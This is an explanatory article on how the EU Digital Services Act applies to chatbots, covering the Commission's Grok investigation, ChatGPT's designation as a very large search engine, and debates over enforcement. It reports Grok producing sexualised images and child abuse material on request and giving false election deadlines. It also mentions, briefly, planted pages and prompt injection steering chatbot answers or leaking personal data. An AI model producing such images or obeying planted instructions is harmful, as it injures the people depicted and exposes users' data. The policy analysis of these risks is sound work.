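Under the DSA, a chatbot's maker breaks the law if it fails to look for a serious risk, or finds one and does too little about it. A false answer, such as naming the wrong pope, is not in itself a breach.

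The DSA lists systemic risks without defining the term, so it is hard to say what counts as doing enough about them. DSA Observatory's *The DSA’s Systemic Risk Framework* found that companies used inconsistent methods in the reports they published in November 2024 and made little effort to define the term. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, must publish a yearly overview of the main risks and remedies. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) criticises the first overview for largely describing existing material. A company assessing a chatbot for the first time therefore has few good examples to follow.

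### The Grok investigation

Sexualised images prompted the Commission's investigation of Grok. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could get Grok to undress people in photographs with a short request. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) writes that Grok produced, and X spread, at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images.

On 26 January 2026, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service, and whether it sent the Commission a special risk assessment before launching Grok's features (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The same day, the Commission widened a December 2023 case about X's recommender system, the software that chooses which posts to show each user. That case now also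 covers X's announced switch to a recommender based on Grok.

The images had little to do with retrieved text, because users supplied both the photograph and the request. A ruling that X should have prevented them would not settle what X must do about false or hostile posts that Grok reads. In its announcement, the Commission mentions illegal content, gender-based violence and physical and mental well-being, but not elections or disinformation.

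Two parts of the case could still matter for retrieved content. One is the special risk assessment, which should cover Grok's features in general. Reading other people's posts is one of the most important features, and an assessment that covered hateful threads might have revealed the risk of the antisemitic replies of July 2025.

The other is the new recommender. If it uses a language model to read posts and decide which to promote, people will have a reason to tailor their posts to the model, much as companies write pages to steer AI search answers. The Commission has not said publicly that it is looking into this.

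### Whether X had to assess Grok

X has published three annual risk reports since the DSA took effect, and Vergnolle found that none mentions Grok as a risk. Grok is not a designated service, so the strictest duties apply to it only through X. After studying the legal and technical connections between the two, she concluded that Grok is either part of X's service or a "related system" under Article 34, so X should have assessed it in either case.

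In *Digital Services Act as AI governance*, Yaşar (2026) had reached a similar but more cautious conclusion in January. The DSA does not define "related system", but under one of its recitals (the explanatory notes at the start of an EU law), companies should consider all algorithmic systems that may contribute to a risk. X users can open Grok in a tab, tag it in a thread and post what it produces. xAI bought X in March 2025, and Musk said at the time that their futures were "intertwined". A recital in the AI Act, the EU's separate AI law, indicates that general-purpose AI built into a very large online platform (VLOP) comes under the DSA's risk rules.

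Yaşar's main doubt about applying the DSA to Grok is that lawmakers wrote it for services that pass on other people's content, whereas Grok generates its own. This doubt is weaker for the @grok account, whose replies are posts on X that other users see, than for Grok's separate website and app, where conversations may never appear on X.

The reports also suggest that X underestimated risks it did consider. According to Vergnolle, X described child sexual abuse material in one report as a "highly adversarial area" but rated the risk of its spread as low because X had controls in place. She contrasts this rating with what was happening on X. She also finds it hard to reconcile Grok's estimated 83.5 million monthly users in late 2025 with a Washington Post report that its safety team had only two or three people for most of that year.

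X's public statements in January were about the images. X first warned that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. This put the responsibility on users, as Musk had done after Grok praised Hitler. As criticism grew, X admitted "lapses in safeguards" and said it had stopped the @grok account from editing pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Vergnolle reports no explanation from X for leaving Grok out of its risk reports. Her article argues for stronger enforcement, but anyone can check her central finding because the reports are public.

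On 3 December 2026, Vergnolle described the investigation as unfinished. The Commission can impose temporary measures if X makes no meaningful changes, according to the Law Society Gazette's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU* (2026). It could also accept commitments from X to fix the problems, according to Bellissens's *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (2026).

Past cases suggest that the Grok investigation will take years. In late 2025, the Commission fined X 120 million euros, the first penalty under the DSA, after a two-year investigation that found its blue checkmarks deceptive. The Commission opened proceedings against Meta over scam advertisements in April 2024 and announced preliminary findings 32 months later, on 3 December 2026. At that pace, X would get preliminary findings on Grok around September 2028. xAI will probably have replaced the model several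 times by then.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (VLOSE) on 31 August 2026, making it the first generative AI service in the strictest tier. OpenAI had reported an average of 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT search in the EU over the six months to March 2026, more than three and a half times the threshold. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed in a statement quoted by PYMNTS that the figure includes only people who use ChatGPT to search.

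OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Designation does not mean that OpenAI has done anything wrong. Mast (2026) writes in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf* that missing the deadline would not trigger an automatic penalty.

The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites" and returns results "in any format". ChatGPT fits this definition fairly well when it searches. Mast, who researches media law, considers the classification defensible because the definition does not require a list of links. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) cites a recital in the AI Act that describes a chatbot searching the web and combining what it finds into a single answer.

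But ChatGPT also answers many questions without searching, so the Commission calls it a "hybrid service". The designation still names ChatGPT as a whole, and lawyers disagree about how far the duties extend. The Commission had not published the full decision when Mast commented on 2 September.

| Use of ChatGPT | Why the duties might apply | Why they might not |
|---|---|---|
| It searches the web to name the candidates in a local election | It is searching websites in response to a query | It writes its own answer instead of passing on other people's text |
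| It discusses whom to vote for without searching | The chat function may be a "related system" | It is not searching any websites |
| Somebody uses a custom version that another user has published | Users write its instructions and share them with the public, as on a platform | The Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, not a platform |

The two election examples come from Politico's reporting, which Stan (2026) describes in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*. Stan also suggests that OpenAI might have welcomed the platform label because platforms generally aren't liable for what their users upload, so the label could have implied that ChatGPT's answers were somebody else's content. Lorente and Gardhouse think the Commission should treat ChatGPT as both a search engine and a platform. They avoid the problem Stan raises by applying the platform rules to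 the instructions that users write for custom versions of ChatGPT, not to the model's answers.

Before the designation, the legal scholar Joan Barata argued in Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA* that only some of ChatGPT's features are really search. He distinguished tools that help people search from tools that deliver "elaborated answers", even when those answers start from a search. In Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*, Marco Bassini of Tilburg University argues that search engines are legally expected to be neutral towards the content they find, but a chatbot that selects and rewrites material may be doing something closer to editing.

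This distinction would be awkward in practice. ChatGPT gave VRT the wrong extreme weather figures because it misread a good page. If the duties covered finding pages but not writing answers, OpenAI would not have to consider that kind of error.

Separating the chat from the search would be just as hard. Because retrieved pages stay in the context, a planted page could affect a reply several turns later, even if ChatGPT runs no search for that reply. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that ChatGPT uses search for 46 percent of queries, but the share of answers that depend on retrieved text could be higher.

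According to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026), the Commission designated Snapchat's social network but not its messaging service. This is a weak precedent for leaving the chat out of ChatGPT's designation, because private messages between friends are easier to separate from public posts than ChatGPT's answers are from its searches.

Mast expects the Commission to designate other chatbots with comparable search functions once they pass 45 million users. If Grok's own website and app passed that threshold, the Commission could apply the duties to Grok directly, without having to show that it is a related system of X.

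### Choosing and citing sources

Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the duties cover how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources. The DSA's recitals list algorithmic amplification and curation as causes of systemic risk, and choosing five pages out of thousands is a form of curation. Both work for AWO, a Brussels consultancy that advises organisations on such laws, and they proposed designating ChatGPT three years earlier. Their argument on this point is still convincing, because ranking is the central function of any search engine and it would be strange if a VLOSE did not have to assess it.

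The DSA's risk rules cover a chatbot's poor choice of source only if it creates one of the risks the DSA lists. Gemini's use of an eBay listing to answer a question about Chinese exports probably would not create one. Giving users outdated voting rules could affect an election, and false medical advice could harm public health. A prompt injection attack that made a chatbot send out personal data could count as a risk to fundamental rights, which include privacy, although lawmakers did not have such attacks in mind when they wrote the DSA in 2022.

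Publishers have a separate claim based on media pluralism, because chatbots influence which news sites people visit. Lorente and Gardhouse cite research in which Google users who saw an AI summary were almost half as likely to click on a link. They also cite an estimate that ChatGPT sent 25 million visits to news websites between January and May 2025, up from 1 million a year earlier. OpenAI may therefore have to consider whether its licensing deals give some publishers an advantage, even if the pages ChatGPT cites are accurate.

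The case against Meta suggests how thorough a risk assessment the Commission expects. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta did not sufficiently assess specific tactics that scammers repeatedly used. The Commission also found evidence that Meta had failed to learn from experience, although the risk stayed largely the same through four annual reports. Meta can still contest these findings. By the same standard, OpenAI would have to examine known tactics, such as fake product rankings and hidden instructions, and report whether its defences had reduced them, rather than just list "misinformation" as a risk.

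Article 40 could also help researchers settle arguments like the one over the Pravda network, in which outsiders could see only the pages that chatbots cited. Vetted researchers could ask OpenAI for the full search results behind a set of answers, perhaps answers to their own test questions, to avoid exposing other people's conversations. Getting the data may not be easy, according to the introduction to Mast's comments. But AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated systems, is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews take visitors away from news sites.

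Some EU rules written for older services fit chatbots imperfectly. For example, a very large online search engine (VLOSE) with a recommender system must offer a version that does not rely on a profile of the user, but Bassini points out that nobody has established when a chatbot contains a recommender. If a search shaped by ChatGPT's memory counts, a user whose stored memories include being vegan and living in San Francisco would have a right to restaurant results that don't use those memories.

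OpenAI must also keep a public archive of advertisements. A few weeks before the designation, it announced that companies would be able to advertise in ChatGPT across Europe. The archive will not list companies that influence answers by writing "best of" pages, because they do not buy advertising from OpenAI.

### A letter from five states

American officials have tried a less formal approach. When President Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential race in July 2024, Grok wrongly told users that the ballot deadline had passed in nine states, which implied that Kamala Harris could not replace him on the ballot there. Other people repeated the claim in posts that reached millions.

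On 5 August, the chief election officials of Minnesota, Pennsylvania, Michigan, Washington and New Mexico sent Musk an open letter asking him to fix Grok immediately. According to AFP's *X's AI chatbot spread election misinformation, US officials say* (2024), X corrected the false answer on 31 July, more than a week after it first appeared and five days before the letter. Later in August, X made Grok direct people who asked about the election to Vote.gov, a government website.

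Sending users to an official page was a good fix for this problem because a public body publishes the correct voting deadlines. X also made the change within weeks, whereas the Commission's investigation of Grok has lasted more than ten months.

However, the letter was only a request, so X did not have to find out why Grok had been wrong, test it on other election questions, or let anyone check the result. Officials also had to notice the error first, and they had an unusually strong case because Grok had contradicted their own published deadlines. A person whom Grok falsely accuses of a crime would have much less influence over X. Under the DSA, X should look for such problems before anyone complains, although X's three reports show how easily a company can leave something out.

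### Other regulators and Meta AI

Several national authorities have also acted against Grok, mostly over the sexualised images. In Britain, the communications regulator Ofcom is investigating under the Online Safety Act, and the data protection regulator has opened a separate inquiry. MediaLaws lists an Irish data protection case, a reported raid by French authorities on X's Paris office, and campaigners' request for an urgent court order in Amsterdam.

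These authorities examine different questions about Grok. A data protection regulator considers whether the company had the right to process someone's photograph or personal details, while a criminal court considers whether somebody committed an offence. Neither would normally examine how Grok chooses which posts to rely on. Within the EU, the DSA leaves that to the Commission, because national DSA regulators lose the power to act on a suspected breach once the Commission has opened proceedings. This avoids conflicting decisions across the 27 member states, but a slow Commission investigation delays DSA enforcement throughout the EU.

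Meta AI would be the obvious second test of how the law applies to a chatbot inside a social network. Meta has built it into Facebook and Instagram, which are both VLOPs, so the argument that X should have assessed Grok as a related system also applies to Meta. According to MediaLaws, any platform that adds a conversational assistant or AI summaries is likely to need a new assessment if the feature materially changes its risks.

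A service counts as an online platform if it stores information for its users and makes it available to the public at their request. Meta AI may itself meet this definition. Lorente and Gardhouse note that Meta had begun to show some users' conversations with the chatbot publicly. They think ChatGPT conversations don't meet the definition, because OpenAI offers links for sharing a conversation but no public feed.

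Meta AI is only partly comparable to Grok, because Grok's answers appear publicly beneath the post in question, whereas the same error in a private conversation with Meta AI would reach one person. The Commission's findings on Meta's scam advertisements do not concern Meta AI, so they include no ruling on either public or private chatbot answers.

### Enforcement and its critics

Vergnolle thinks the EU should enforce the law it has before passing more. An EU ban on AI tools that undress people in pictures took effect in the first week of December 2026, but X already had a duty to assess and reduce the risk from such tools. She also argues that if the Commission cannot get results on child abuse images, which are plainly illegal, it has little chance of getting them on disinformation. Her first point is hard to dispute, but the second may be too pessimistic, since the Commission could make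 progress on elections or public health even if the Grok case drags on.

The objection about scope is partly right, because lawmakers wrote the DSA before chatbots became popular and parts of it fit them poorly. Mast suggests that the AI Act could deal with risks from the model while the DSA covers the service people use. That division suits retrieved content, because tests of the model alone can miss harm that also depends on its search tool and permissions.

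Freedom of speech is a more serious concern. Most of the false claims that chatbots repeat are legal to publish, and the Commission would gain considerable influence over the news if it could fine a company over which newspapers its chatbot cites. The vagueness of "systemic risk" adds to the danger. PPC Land's *Systemic risk* reports that academic critics think this vagueness leaves the law open to political pressure and to bargaining with the companies it regulates.

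The Commission could reduce this danger by focusing on how a chatbot works rather than which opinions it repeats. For example, it could ask OpenAI to measure how often cited pages support ChatGPT's answers, or how often planted instructions succeed. Neither measurement requires an official to decide which side of a political argument is true. It is harder to judge neutrally which sources are reliable, so the Commission has more reason to require openness about how sources are chosen than to impose a particular list.

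American pressure affects how firmly the Commission acts, not whether the law applies. In September 2026, the US Justice Department applied to support X's request that the EU's General Court annul the fine over X's checkmarks. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying the EU has a "sovereign right" to make laws that protect its citizens. The Commission has continued to enforce the DSA. In July it approved X's action plan for complying with the law, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026), and it issued its findings against Meta ten weeks after the American intervention.
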